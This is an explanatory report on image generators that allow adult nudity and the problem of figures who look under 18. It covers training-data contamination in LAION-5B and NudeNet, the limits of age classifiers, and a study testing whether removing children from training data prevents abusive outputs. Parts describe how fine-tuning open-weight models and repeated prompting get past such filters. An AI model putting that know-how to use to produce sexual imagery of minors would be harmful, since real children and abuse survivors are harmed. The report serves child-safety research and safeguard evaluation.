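# Image generators that allow nudity and the problem of people who look under 18

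## How an image generator works and what allowing nudity changes

A text-to-image model is a computer program that turns a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. Companies run these models behind websites and apps, and some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Many services block all nudity. Others have an explicit mode, which is a setting or product rule that lets the generator produce nudity or sexual images of adults. These services still forbid any sexual picture of a minor.

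The ban on minors is hard to apply to generated images because a generated person has no birth date. A passport could settle whether the person in a photograph was 17 or 19 when it was taken, but a generated figure has only an apparent age, the age a viewer or a program would give it from looks alone.

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is imagery that sexually depicts a person under 18. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) starts from the US legal definition, which covers visual depictions of sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18. Countries differ in how they treat drawings, cartoons and other fictional depictions, and therefore in how they treat some generated images.

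### The harm in synthetic images

A good deal of the synthetic material shows real children rather than invented ones. In the United Kingdom, under-18s can report nude or sexual images of themselves to Report Remove, a service that the counselling line Childline runs with the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit that works to remove CSAM from the internet. According to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026), 420 reports in the first half of 2026 involved images that the child believed to be at least partly fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Children may be mistaken about how an image was made, but suspected fakes also rose among the reports where analysts confirmed that the imagery met the legal threshold, from 221 in all of 2025 to 268 in the first half of 2026. The children who ring Childline about such pictures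 are often frightened and ashamed, and the pictures expose them to extortion.

Abuse survivors are victimised again when someone uses old images of them to make new ones. The IWF's annual report, quoted in The Christian Institute's *AI-made child abuse videos see 260-fold increase* (2026), warns that this happens often. The IWF found 3,440 AI videos of abuse in 2025, and its *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) describes many as showing real and recognisable children.

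Investigators also find it increasingly hard to tell synthetic images from photographs, as Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews. An officer who can't tell them apart may spend days looking for a child who does not exist, which leaves less time to search for real children.

In October 2026 the IWF (2026) announced that it had found more AI-generated child sexual abuse images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026), which relies on reporting by the Guardian, puts the half-year figure at 6,310, compared with just over 4,500 for all of 2025. Both figures count only still images. The 2025 total of 8,029 in the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) also includes videos, so it isn't comparable. None of these figures measures how much material exists, since they depend on what the public reports and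 where analysts look.

### From captions to pictures

Developers train a text-to-image model on a very large collection of captioned images, often billions of them. Creţu and colleagues describe the common design as having three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers. An autoencoder compresses an image into a much smaller array of numbers and can expand that array back into an image. A denoising network sits between them and does what most people would call drawing.

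Most current systems are diffusion models, and the idea behind them is odd enough to need a moment. During training, the developer's software takes the compressed form of an image, z₀, and mixes it with random noise ε:

z_t = α_t z₀ + σ_t ε

Here t is the stage of the process, and α_t and σ_t set how much of the image and how much noise the mixture contains at that stage. The network receives the mixture, the stage and the caption, and has to predict the noise. Over many images it learns to associate words with visual patterns, because a caption such as "red bus in the rain" helps it work out what the noise is covering. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and gives the network a prompt in place of the caption. It removes a little of the predicted noise, then repeats. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) uses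 a model that takes 28 such steps.

A short prompt can't specify everything in a picture, so the model has to fill in the rest. A request for "a doctor" may regularly produce a man in a white coat, and "a wedding cake" a tall, white, tiered one, even though the user mentioned neither sex nor colour. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) calls this "attribute hallucination". In a simpler example from Yamamoto and colleagues, the prompt "capital letter a" produced a dark green letter.

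The model fills in what the prompt leaves open partly from patterns in its training data and partly, according to *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026), by inferring details from the starting noise. The same prompt run on different noise produces a different picture. To study when details take shape, Yamamoto and colleagues trained a language model to read the image model's internal state partway through generation and answer questions about the finished picture. Its answers about things the prompt had specified were about equally good at steps 6, 13 and 21. Its answers about unspecified things tended to improve at later steps. The layout and lighting of a scene were readable early, while clothing, hair and colours became much more readable later. The study covered one image model, and a poor early answer may mean that the language model misread the internal state, not that the detail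 was still unsettled. Still, the result fits the general point that the prompt doesn't specify much of what a viewer will see.

An image generator has to give a person some apparent age, even when the prompt doesn't mention one. A figure reading on a park bench will look 12 or 30 or 70. Stating an age in the prompt helps less than one might expect. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), an audit of ordinary portrait faces from eight models, found that faces generated for the 10–19 and 20–39 age groups were often impossible to tell apart by eye. The audit attributes the confusion to the images themselves, not to the software used to sort them. This overlap is especially serious for the rule against sexual images of minors because it falls around age 18, where the rule draws its line. A youthful-appearing output, meaning a generated figure who looks or may look under 18, can appear whatever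 the prompt says.

### Joining things seen separately

Text-to-image models can also draw things that were never in their training data. This ability, called concept combination, accounts for much of their appeal. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) repeats the standard example of a chair in the form of an avocado. A model that has seen avocados and chairs can produce the combination without having seen one.

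An image generator's ability to go beyond its training images has limits. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on simple geometric shapes, so that they knew exactly what each model had seen. When asked for new combinations of properties such as colour and shape, models that had seen many different combinations a few times each did better than models that had seen few combinations many times. Models did badly when asked for something outside their training range. Those that had only seen two to seven circles drew the right number about half the time when asked for none, one, eight or nine.

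Such limits are a poor safeguard against undesirable combinations, because large captioned image collections are far more varied than a set of coloured shapes, and nobody can yet predict which combinations a given model will manage. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) describes the mechanisms behind this ability as still unclear. Creţu and colleagues conclude that no one can currently prove that a model will never produce a certain kind of image, and that testing every prompt with every pattern of starting noise is infeasible.

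Removing abuse images from the training data may not be enough because of concept combination. The legal definition of CSAM joins two concepts, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct. A model trained on ordinary pictures of children and, separately, adult sexual content may be able to combine them even if its training data contained no abuse images. Creţu and colleagues therefore argue that a developer who relies on filtering the training data to prevent this has to remove at least one of the two concepts entirely. The child-safety organisations Thorn and All Tech Is Human similarly recommend keeping images of children out of any dataset that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations.

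### Where a safeguard can sit

The training data is the earliest place to intervene. Removing material from it changes the model itself, so the effect remains wherever someone runs the model. But it also makes the model worse at producing innocent images. In the most drastic version, researchers removed every picture of a person and then could not get the model to draw people at all, which would make it useless for most of what customers want.

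The next opportunity comes when a user types a prompt. Software can check the request and refuse it before the model draws anything, which takes little computing power. If the product also accepts photographs for editing, software can check the uploaded image at the same point, which matters a great deal for protecting real children's likenesses. A prompt check can stop a request that mentions a minor, but it can't catch a youthful-looking figure generated from a prompt that never mentioned age, because the image doesn't exist yet.

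A product can check the finished picture before delivering it, and this is the first point at which it can assess how old the person in the picture looks. Many products run several checks in sequence, called a filter stack, so that one may catch what another missed. A company can enforce these checks only when it runs the model on its own computers, because someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can leave them out.

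Last, a company can review accounts after the fact. Staff or software can detect a pattern across many requests that no single request would reveal, then close the account and report it to the authorities. But by then the pictures already exist. Hash matching, which finds known images by comparing digital fingerprints, helps check uploads and clean datasets, but it misses newly generated pictures because their fingerprints aren't on any list.

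### Classifiers and their mistakes

Most of these checks depend on classifiers, which are programs that assign an image or a text to a category. They usually do this by giving it a score and comparing the score with a threshold. A score above the threshold triggers the block.

A packing plant checks 1,000 eggs for cracks, and 50 of them are cracked. A camera and a classifier give each egg a score between 0 and 1. With the threshold at 0.5, the machine diverts 60 eggs, of which 45 are cracked. Recall is the share of actual cases that a classifier catches, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, here 45 of 60, or 75%. Five cracked eggs go to the shops and 15 good ones are wasted.

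Suppose the owner minds the cracked eggs more than the waste and lowers the threshold to 0.3. The machine then diverts 120 eggs, 49 of them cracked. Recall rises to 98%, precision drops to 41%, and 71 good eggs are lost. The owner can trade one kind of mistake for the other by moving the threshold, but needs a better classifier to reduce both.

Precision also depends on how rare cracked eggs are. If the threshold is back at 0.5 and the 50 cracked eggs are among 10,000 eggs instead of 1,000, the machine still catches 45 of them. At the same error rate, however, it also throws out about 157 good eggs, and precision falls to 22%. The classifier is no worse than before, but there are many more good eggs for it to misclassify.

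### With nudity banned and with nudity allowed

If a generator bans all nudity, its check on the finished picture only has to detect nudity. It doesn't have to establish how old the figure looks, because it blocks a nude figure of 70 just as it blocks one who might be 17. The nudity classifier will make mistakes, but the company can set a cautious threshold, because a false alarm deprives a user of little more than a beach scene or a marble statue. If the company also runs an age check, an abusive image gets through only if both checks miss it.

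Customers use an explicit mode to get nudity, so the nudity classifier can no longer refuse a picture by itself, though it can still flag nude pictures for a closer check. The decision now depends on how old each nude figure looks. This is easy to judge for most figures, and the difficult cases are mostly those who could pass for 17 or for 23. If the company blocks everyone who might be under 25, it will refuse many pictures that its own rules allow. This over-blocking affects paying adults who asked for pictures of other adults. A threshold closer to 18 refuses fewer of their requests but lets more youthful-looking figures through.

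A company that bans nudity can set its line well away from the hard cases, for example by also refusing swimwear. A company that sells pictures of nude adults has to accept young adults or explain to its customers why a 22-year-old doesn't count as an adult. One could object that nudity and sex are no clearer as categories than age. Creţu and colleagues chose to remove "person under 18" from training data because they found it narrower and less ambiguous than "sexually explicit conduct", which is notoriously hard to define. That reasoning works for photographs, since the people in them had ages, but it carries over badly to generated figures, which have no actual age.

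At the egg plant, someone could also check the machine's results by holding an egg up to a lamp to see whether it was cracked. Without such checks, nobody could have worked out the machine's recall and precision. A generated figure has no actual age to check. To test an age classifier on generated pictures, a company needs people to label them first, and those labels are themselves judgements of apparent age.

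## Abuse images in LAION-5B and other scraped datasets

Unlike generated figures, people in photographs have real ages, but a dataset scraped from the web doesn't record those ages. A developer who scrapes nude pictures has no proof that everyone in them is an adult. Some scraped pictures show the sexual abuse of children.

The best-documented case is LAION-5B, a collection of more than 5.8 billion captioned image links that the non-profit LAION assembled in 2022. Stability AI helped pay for it, and Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image generators, was trained on parts of it. Google also used LAION data for the first version of its Imagen model, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024).

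### A dataset made of links

LAION-5B is a list of web links to images, each with a caption and a few details, such as the image's dimensions and an estimate of how likely it is to be explicit. LAION took the links from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The captions are alt text, the descriptions that websites can attach to images for people who can't see them. LAION then used software to remove entries whose captions clearly didn't match their images. The dataset doesn't include the images themselves, so anyone who wants to train a model on it has to download them from wherever they are still online.

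Before LAION-5B existed, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) audited its predecessor, LAION-400M, which had about 414 million entries, and warned about its contents in *Multimodal datasets*. They searched the dataset for ordinary words and often got pornography, including scenes of rape. LAION had put the share of explicit images below 1%.

The search page might have been at fault, so they also checked the dataset directly. They took every entry whose caption contained one of three ordinary words and looked for terms that suggest pornography. Depending on the word, between 16% and 34% of the entries had such a term in the caption or the link. The test is crude because several of the terms have innocent uses, but it casts doubt on LAION's labels for explicit images, which LAION had described as erring on the side of caution. For one of the three words, 11,782 entries contained a suspicious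 term. LAION had labeled 164 of them as explicit and 9,327 as unlikely to be explicit.

Birhane and her co-authors did not count child sexual abuse images. But LAION's leaders discussed the possibility that their data contained some in public chats as early as 2021, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse Material*. When LAION released LAION-5B, it warned that harmful content might remain and advised against using the dataset for finished products.

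### Thiel's search

In 2023 David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, tried to find out how much abuse material was in LAION-5B. In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed him nine days after his report came out. Thiel said that before the report the evidence had been anecdotal, partly because people cannot legally search for such images. In about September 2023 an outsider told his team about suspicious entries and said that nobody would act on them. The team found no matches in the first sample but went on to check others.

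The team used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's perceptual fingerprint with those of known abuse images. These fingerprints can still match after someone has slightly altered a picture. The researchers sent links to the service, and Microsoft's computers fetched and compared the images, so nobody at Stanford had to download or look at them. By default the service accepted five requests a second. Checking the whole dataset at that rate would have taken about 37 years, so Thiel's team concentrated on the entries most likely to be abuse images.

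When PhotoDNA reported a match, the team sent the link to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity whose analysts are allowed to view such material and ruled out false matches. The team used the confirmed matches to choose further candidates. It also ran a classifier from Thorn over images that PhotoDNA didn't recognise, and sent the highest-scoring results to C3P. The team also compared exact fingerprints with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the clearinghouse to which American companies must report suspected CSAM.

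*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reports in its abstract many hundreds of known abuse images, and new ones that outside bodies verified. 404 Media reported a total of 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside bodies validated 1,008. The other 2,218 remained suspected, and some may well have been abuse images.

The team examined about 32 million entries, roughly half a percent of the dataset, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). Multiplying 1,008 by 200 would not give a valid total for the whole dataset, because the team deliberately picked the entries most likely to be abuse images. Thiel still called the count a significant undercount, with good reason. About 30% of the links his team checked were already dead, and he expected abuse images to disappear from the web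 faster than others. A company that downloaded the dataset in 2022 could have received pictures that nobody could check in 2023. Fingerprint matching also misses abuse images that no organisation has recorded, and Thorn's classifier could only partly make up for that. Thiel told Hendrix that the true number was probably at least 30% higher, and his gut feeling was that it was two to five times what he had found.

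C3P's analysts could not classify some of the pictures because they couldn't tell how old the person was. Thiel also found many intimate pictures that people had probably never agreed to publish, and viewers often can't tell whether the people in those are adults either. So some of the photographs a generator learns from show people whose age is unclear.

### Withdrawal and the cleaned version

LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. LAION (2023) called this a temporary precaution. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it added that European data protection law required abuse images to be deleted immediately. LAION later complained that it had learned of the findings from the press, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months.

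Withdrawing the dataset could not remove the copies that other people had made. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, open datasets are hard to clean or recall because no central authority hosts the data. Thiel concluded in his report that anyone who had downloaded the images, even in late 2023, possessed thousands of illegal ones. He told Hendrix that possession laws had not been written with this situation in mind and that nobody was quite sure how they applied.

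Thiel had at first expected to find the links to abuse images and delete them. But anyone can compare the old and new versions of a public dataset, so if LAION had removed only those links, the difference between the versions would have been a list of where to find the images.

LAION solved this when it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It obtained about 16 million fingerprints of known or suspected abuse images from the IWF and C3P, and more from Thiel. LAION (2024) compared these with fingerprints it had already computed for its own entries, so its staff didn't need to open any links. It removed 2,236 matching entries, including the 1,008 from Thiel's report. It also removed tens of millions of other entries, so the matches are hidden among them. Owners of old copies can delete everything missing from the new version without learning which links were illegal.

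LAION published two editions. The milder one leaves out about 65 million entries that LAION's software rated as very probably explicit and whose captions contained suspicious terms. The stricter one leaves out about 176 million entries, and LAION believes this removes most explicit images of any kind. LAION also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose private information about children, although the linked pictures were not abusive.

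C3P's fingerprints matched 1,129 entries and Thiel's matched 1,714, with some overlap, while the IWF's 2.2 million fingerprints matched only 18. Checking LAION-5B against the IWF's list alone would have left more than 2,000 suspect links in place.

LAION calls its count of 2,236 links a strict upper bound and says that it refutes claims of many thousands, but the count covers only material that the partner organisations knew about in July 2024. LAION also matched exact fingerprints, which miss any picture that has been changed. It argues that more than half of the links are probably dead. If so, someone who downloads the dataset today would get fewer of the images, but this reveals little about what a company received in 2022. Thiel's estimate of two to five times his own count is a guess, and LAION's figures don't rule it out.

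LAION originally tried to keep abuse images out of its dataset with software that compared each picture with a list of unwanted terms. Thiel pointed out that being under age is a legal concept, which a model trained on captions doesn't really learn. He thought LAION could have caught every known abuse image by working with a child-protection organisation from the start. LAION now agrees that filters alone aren't reliable enough, and urges others who collect web data to use such organisations' fingerprint lists.

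Checking a dataset against a list of known abuse images catches only the images listed at the time of the check. Thiel noticed the same gap on the websites the pictures came from. Many platforms check images when users upload them, so pictures posted before the checks began, or before anyone had listed them, can stay up for years. He suggested that platforms also scan the images they already store.

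### Abuse images in a nudity detector's training data

A developer who wants to remove explicit images from a dataset needs a classifier that recognises nudity, which must be trained on pictures of naked people. Researchers have often used NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites. In 2025 C3P reported that the collection contained nearly 680 images that analysts knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful images of minors. More than 120 showed identified or known victims. C3P looked only for material it already knew, so this count is also a minimum.

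That is about one image in a thousand, compared with roughly one confirmed image in six million for LAION-5B. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because C3P counted a wider range of harmful images and searched differently. Still, one would expect a large gap, because most of LAION-5B consists of ordinary web pictures, whereas whoever compiled NudeNet looked for nudity and used sources that did not reliably establish anyone's age.

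The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset used for developing AI moderation tools* also reports that more than 250 academic works cited the collection, used it or used a classifier trained on it. The collection had been available for download since June 2019. Of the 50 works the Centre examined more closely, 13 had used the images themselves and 29 had used the classifier or model. The site that offered the collection made the identified images unavailable after the Centre sent a removal notice.

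The children in these images were harmed when their pictures spread to the computers of researchers, who mostly wanted to make the internet safer. The images did not teach a nudity classifier to produce abuse, because a classifier can't generate images. C3P recommends that anyone who distributes or uses such a dataset check it with an organisation able to verify images, and that university ethics boards ask where the data came from.

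### Amazon's million reports

In 2025 Amazon sent NCMEC about 1.1 million reports of suspected abuse images in web data it had gathered to train AI models, and almost all were false alarms.

Amazon had compared the data with a database of known abuse images and removed every match before training. A spokesperson said in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, that Amazon chose a loose threshold to miss as little as possible. Amazon's staff later reviewed the 1,098,047 matches. In a letter to the US Senate, Amazon (2026) said that 4,376 were confirmed CSAM and that it had retracted its reports of the other 1,093,671.

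Precision was therefore about 0.4%, far lower than any figure from the egg plant. Yet Amazon scanned billions of items, according to its transparency report for 2025, so the matching software wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand. Abuse images were so rare in the data that even at this error rate, false matches far outnumbered real ones.

A loose threshold is sensible for choosing training data, because a model loses very little when a developer throws away a million harmless pictures out of billions. But Amazon also sent each match to NCMEC without looking at it, which left NCMEC and the police to deal with the mistakes. Amazon's reports also left out where the images had come from. NCMEC told the Senate that none of the 1.1 million reports was actionable, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*.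 The reports included more than 4,000 real abuse images, which NCMEC could not trace or get taken down.

The reports also misled the public. In July 2025 the New York Times wrote that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, 380,000 of them from Amazon, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that NCMEC's form had a single checkbox for generative AI, which companies ticked for anything from a picture that a user had generated to an old photograph in training data. None of Amazon's reports concerned an AI-generated image, but for half a year journalists and at least one Senate press release described them as if they did.

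NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts more than 12,000 reports from companies other than Amazon about CSAM in training data, almost three times Amazon's confirmed total. It does not say how many have been verified. In January, an NCMEC official had still described the other companies' reports as a handful, though she said they contained enough detail to be useful. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they had found and reported suspected material. Meta said it searches its data but wouldn't say whether it had found any, and Anthropic said it had reported none from its training data. These figures depend heavily on which companies scan their data and how thoroughly.

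Amazon has since changed its procedure. By August 2026 its staff were checking matches before reporting them, and the reports included the file and its source, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*.

### How much the abuse images matter to a model

Some coverage of Thiel's study went further than the study did. Forbes, in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, reported as a finding that LAION-5B had helped people create abuse images. Thiel was more careful in a passage of the report quoted by 404 Media. He wrote that the presence of abuse images doesn't necessarily have a drastic influence on a model beyond its ability to combine the concepts of children and sexual activity, but that it "likely does still exert influence". He gave no estimate of how much.

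There is a fairly strong case that these images have little influence on a model's general ability. Concept combination can explain how a model produces such images without having seen any. Abuse images were also rare in LAION-5B, making up fewer than one entry in a million even if the true number was five times Thiel's count. Adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children were both far more common, and developers trained the first Stable Diffusion models on both. Thiel told Hendrix that this mixture made the models able to produce CSAM.

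The share of abuse images in the whole dataset may be the wrong measure, however, because some pictures occur many times in scraped data. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) cites an estimate that some 700 million entries, nearly 30% of the English-language part of LAION-5B, are duplicates. An essay in Tech Policy Press notes that image generators sometimes reproduce their training pictures. Thiel was particularly worried about repeated copies of the same abuse image, since they could reinforce the likeness of one victim. A few dozen copies might matter a great deal to that victim even if they add almost nothing to what a model can do in general.

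Counting the images doesn't show how large either effect is. The direct test would be to train two models on otherwise identical data, one with the abuse images and one without, and compare what they produce. To run it, a laboratory would have to keep illegal images, train on them and then try to make more. In December 2023 Thiel listed the effect on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early model, among the topics that still needed study.

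Developers have to remove abuse images whatever the answer to this still open question, because possessing them is illegal and every copy wrongs the child in it. The answer affects how much protection developers can expect from removing them. LAION's stricter edition goes further than removing known abuse images, since it also drops most explicit pictures, but it does not remove one concept completely, as Creţu and colleagues call for.

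### Models that had already learned from the data

Re-LAION-5B did not change models that developers had already trained on the old version. During training, each image slightly adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it draws. The finished model keeps no link to the dataset, so the parameters stay the same if LAION later deletes an entry. To remove that entry's influence, a developer has to train a new model without it or alter the old one. A developer who alters the old model also needs a way to confirm that the change worked.

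Thiel told Hendrix that limiting access to the datasets made some sense, but that most of the harm came from the models. He was most concerned about Stable Diffusion 1.5, on which people had probably built thousands of other models, many of them to produce explicit pictures. His report recommended that developers retire the versions without safety measures and that websites stop distributing them where feasible. PetaPixel reported in September 2024 that Runway, a company that had worked with Stability AI, had recently removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, a large site for sharing AI models, but people had already been able to download it for many months.

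Thiel could examine LAION-5B because its makers had published it. He suspected that other generators had the same problem to varying degrees, including those whose owners keep their training data secret. He wanted outsiders to be able to audit that data.

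## An experiment in removing children from training data

Removing abuse images from a dataset may not be enough, because of concept combination. One proposed remedy is to keep pictures of children and adult sexual content out of the same training set. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), which Thorn wrote with All Tech Is Human and several technology companies, asks developers of open models to make their best efforts not to train on both. It rates the likely effect as "significant", the higher of its two grades.

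A company that bans nudity can follow this advice by removing sexual content from its training data, but one with an explicit mode needs that content, so it would have to remove images of children instead.

According to Thorn, eleven companies have publicly committed to the broader principles behind the recommendation: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Invoke, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. The principles include "addressing the risk" of having children alongside adult sexual content in training data, without specifying how. Meta (2024) said it would apply them "as appropriate". Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* is more definite and lists separating pictures of children from adult sexual content among the measures the company will take.

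A year later, *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) published the companies' own accounts of their progress, which Thorn did not check. Metaphysic, which makes video effects for film studios, said it uses software to separate children from sexual content. The software recognises sexual content with about 95% accuracy but estimates age less accurately. Mistral AI said it removes all nudity, though it doesn't offer its own image generator. Google, Meta and OpenAI mostly described removing abuse images and other harmful material. Stability AI's *Annual Integrity Transparency Report* describes filtering training data with classifiers for sexual content. None of these accounts describes a general-purpose image generator trained without images of children.

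Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) concluded that more companies need measures against concept combination. Thorn has also led work on a recommended practice at the IEEE, the engineering body that developed the Wi-Fi standard. The working group voted in September 2025 to send its draft to ballot, and IEEE's *Enabling Trustworthy Digital Experiences for Children* still lists the practice under a project number.

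All this happened before anyone had tested whether removing children from training data works. Creţu and colleagues did the first such test.

### What to remove and what to test

Creţu and colleagues removed images of children because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 had left out pictures that a classifier scored as highly explicit, but researchers later showed that the model could still produce explicit images.

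The study's definition of a child covers any depiction of a person under 18, including paintings, sculptures and pictures that show only part of a body. If a developer removed only photographs of children, the model could still learn a child's proportions from a statue.

The researchers could not lawfully or ethically test whether a filtered model produces CSAM, so they used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses, with "wearing glasses" in place of "sexually explicit conduct". Like nudity, glasses change how a person looks and can affect whether a viewer takes that person for a child. If filtering works, a model trained on many images of glasses but very few of children should have trouble generating a child wearing glasses.

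### Finding the children

Datasets such as LAION-5B contain billions of pictures, and paying people to sort them would be extremely expensive. The researchers compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding pictures of children. Some estimated age from faces or bodies, some looked for clues in the captions, and some used a model that can answer questions about images. The researchers tested each method on two collections that people had already labelled, one of 10,000 pictures and one of 2,000.

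On the larger collection, the best method that used only captions found 59% of the pictures with children. The best method that used only the image found 88%, and the best combination found 94%, the highest figure in the main comparison. Caetano and colleagues had reported 99% in another study. But as Creţu and colleagues point out, that study did not count drawings and other fictional children, and it tested only those pictures of children whose captions contained words such as "children" or "family", which makes the task easier.

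If a dataset contains 100 million pictures of children, a filter that finds 94% of them leaves six million in place. A filter that finds 99% leaves one million, and one that finds 99.9% leaves 100,000. The researchers estimate that at least 9,800 pictures of children remained in the smaller of the two datasets they filtered for training, and the model trained on it could still draw children.

Nobody knows how few pictures of children a filter would have to leave in a dataset to be effective, or whether their number matters more than their share of the dataset. In *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, a joint project of Thorn and Carnegie Mellon University, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues list the effect of partial cleaning among 15 open problems. They cite research suggesting that a model needs some critical number of examples before it can combine a concept with others.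 If so, a filter could miss some pictures and still work.

The 94% method also wrongly flagged 35% of the test pictures that showed people but no children. On the full dataset, it removed 27% of the pictures, although only about 7% showed a child, so roughly three out of four pictures it removed had no child in them.

Time and cost were also problems. Checking a dataset of about two billion pictures one at a time would take between 10 and 476 years, depending on the method. A developer can speed up some methods by running them on many computers at once, but some commercial services limit how fast customers can send requests. For the larger of the two training datasets, the most accurate method would have taken almost 33 years and cost about $23,400. The researchers instead used a less accurate one that found 87% of the children, which left an estimated 519,000 pictures of children in the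 data.

### Counting requests

Creţu and colleagues measure protection by the number of requests someone has to make before a model produces the unwanted picture. If one request produces it with probability r, the chance of getting at least one such picture in n requests is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If the requests are independent, (1 − r)ⁿ is the chance that none of the n requests produces it. If a model's safeguards fail on 5% of requests (r = 0.05), the chance of at least one failure is about 40% after ten requests and passes 95% at the 59th. Reaching 95% takes 299 requests if r is 0.01 and 2,995 if r is 0.001, or roughly three divided by r. With a safeguard that makes failures ten times rarer, a persistent user needs about ten times as many requests but can still succeed.

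To decide how many requests are enough, the researchers suggest that a developer choose a period, such as 20 years, and require that success take at least that long. The time needed is

t₁ + t₂ × Q

where t₁ is the time it takes to alter the model, t₂ is the time it takes to make and judge one picture, and Q is the number of requests needed for a 95% chance of success. A user of a closed model usually can't alter it, so t₁ is zero and the protection has to come from a very large Q. For an open-weight model, the researchers say, altering it should take about as much effort as training a new one.

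If a picture takes ten seconds to make and judge, 20 years is enough for about 63 million requests, so r would have to be below roughly one in 21 million to meet this standard. Testers would need to look at tens of millions of pictures to confirm a rate that low.

The same formula applies to pictures that no customer was trying to get. Suppose a service with an explicit mode delivers a million nude pictures, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of showing a figure who looks under 18. The service should expect to deliver about ten such pictures, and its chance of delivering none is about one in 22,000.

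### What the filtered models could still draw

The researchers trained image generators on two datasets, one of 2.3 million pictures with carefully edited captions and one of 34.3 million web pictures containing faces. For each dataset, they compared a model trained on all the pictures with one trained on those left after filtering. They kept the training settings, the order of the data and the models' starting values the same, so that any difference would come from the filter.

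The researchers trained only the denoising network from scratch and used an existing text encoder and autoencoder, as most developers do to save money. The filter could not affect what those two parts had already learned.

They then requested pictures of children wearing glasses and showed the results to 1,135 people recruited online. Each person saw 12 pictures, rated on a seven-point scale how confident they were that each one showed a child wearing glasses, and estimated the age of the youngest person in it. The researchers counted a rating as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident.

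Filtering lowered the raters' confidence by more than two points on both datasets. But 12 requests were still enough for a 95% chance of success with the filtered model trained on the smaller dataset, and nine with the other. By the formula, needing 12 requests means that more than one request in five succeeds. Koltermann (2026), *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, a statement from the lead author's institute, puts the difference from an unfiltered model at up to about ten extra requests.

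Removing children from the training data gives modest protection for a closed model, but the researchers found practically none for an open-weight model, because anyone who has the parameters can train it further. After further training on pictures of children, the filtered models needed at most one more request than the unfiltered ones.

The researchers also tested models altered to depict a particular child, and filtering made no significant difference. Only five people rated those pictures, so the test could have missed a small effect. The result is still worrying, because much of the known synthetic abuse material shows real children.

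Thorn had addressed its recommendation specifically to developers of open models. It expected that separating children from adult content would make models harder to misuse directly and harder to alter for misuse. The experiment weakly supports the first expectation and gives little support to the second.

The filter also made the generated children look older. Raters put the children from the unfiltered models at about seven and a half on average, and those from the filtered models at about 15. After the researchers adjusted for differences in style and picture quality, the gap was still at least six years. Further training reduced it to about three years.

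One plausible explanation is that the filter misses teenagers more often than small children. Another is that a model trained on few pictures of children relies more on what it has learned about adults. A 15-year-old is still a child, but is much harder than a seven-year-old to tell from a young adult when a company checks finished pictures. Filtering therefore made unwanted pictures rarer, but it also made the figures in many of the remaining ones closer to the age at which a later check is least reliable.

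### A perfect filter

Catching 94% may not be enough. To test what a filter that missed nothing would achieve, the researchers needed a subject that an existing model could not have seen, because they couldn't build such a filter for children. They chose Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character that appeared in November 2022, after developers had finished Stable Diffusion 1.4.

The model never produced Sprigatito when given its name or descriptions of it. After further training, it could draw the character, including with glasses. This suggests that perfect filtering might protect a closed model but would not protect an open-weight one.

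Sprigatito is an imperfect stand-in for children, however, because people's appearance changes gradually from child to adult. A dataset without anyone under 18 still contains people of 18 and 19, and a model that can draw them can presumably draw someone who passes for 17. Even if a company with an explicit mode detected every child in its training data, it would still have to deal with adults who look young.

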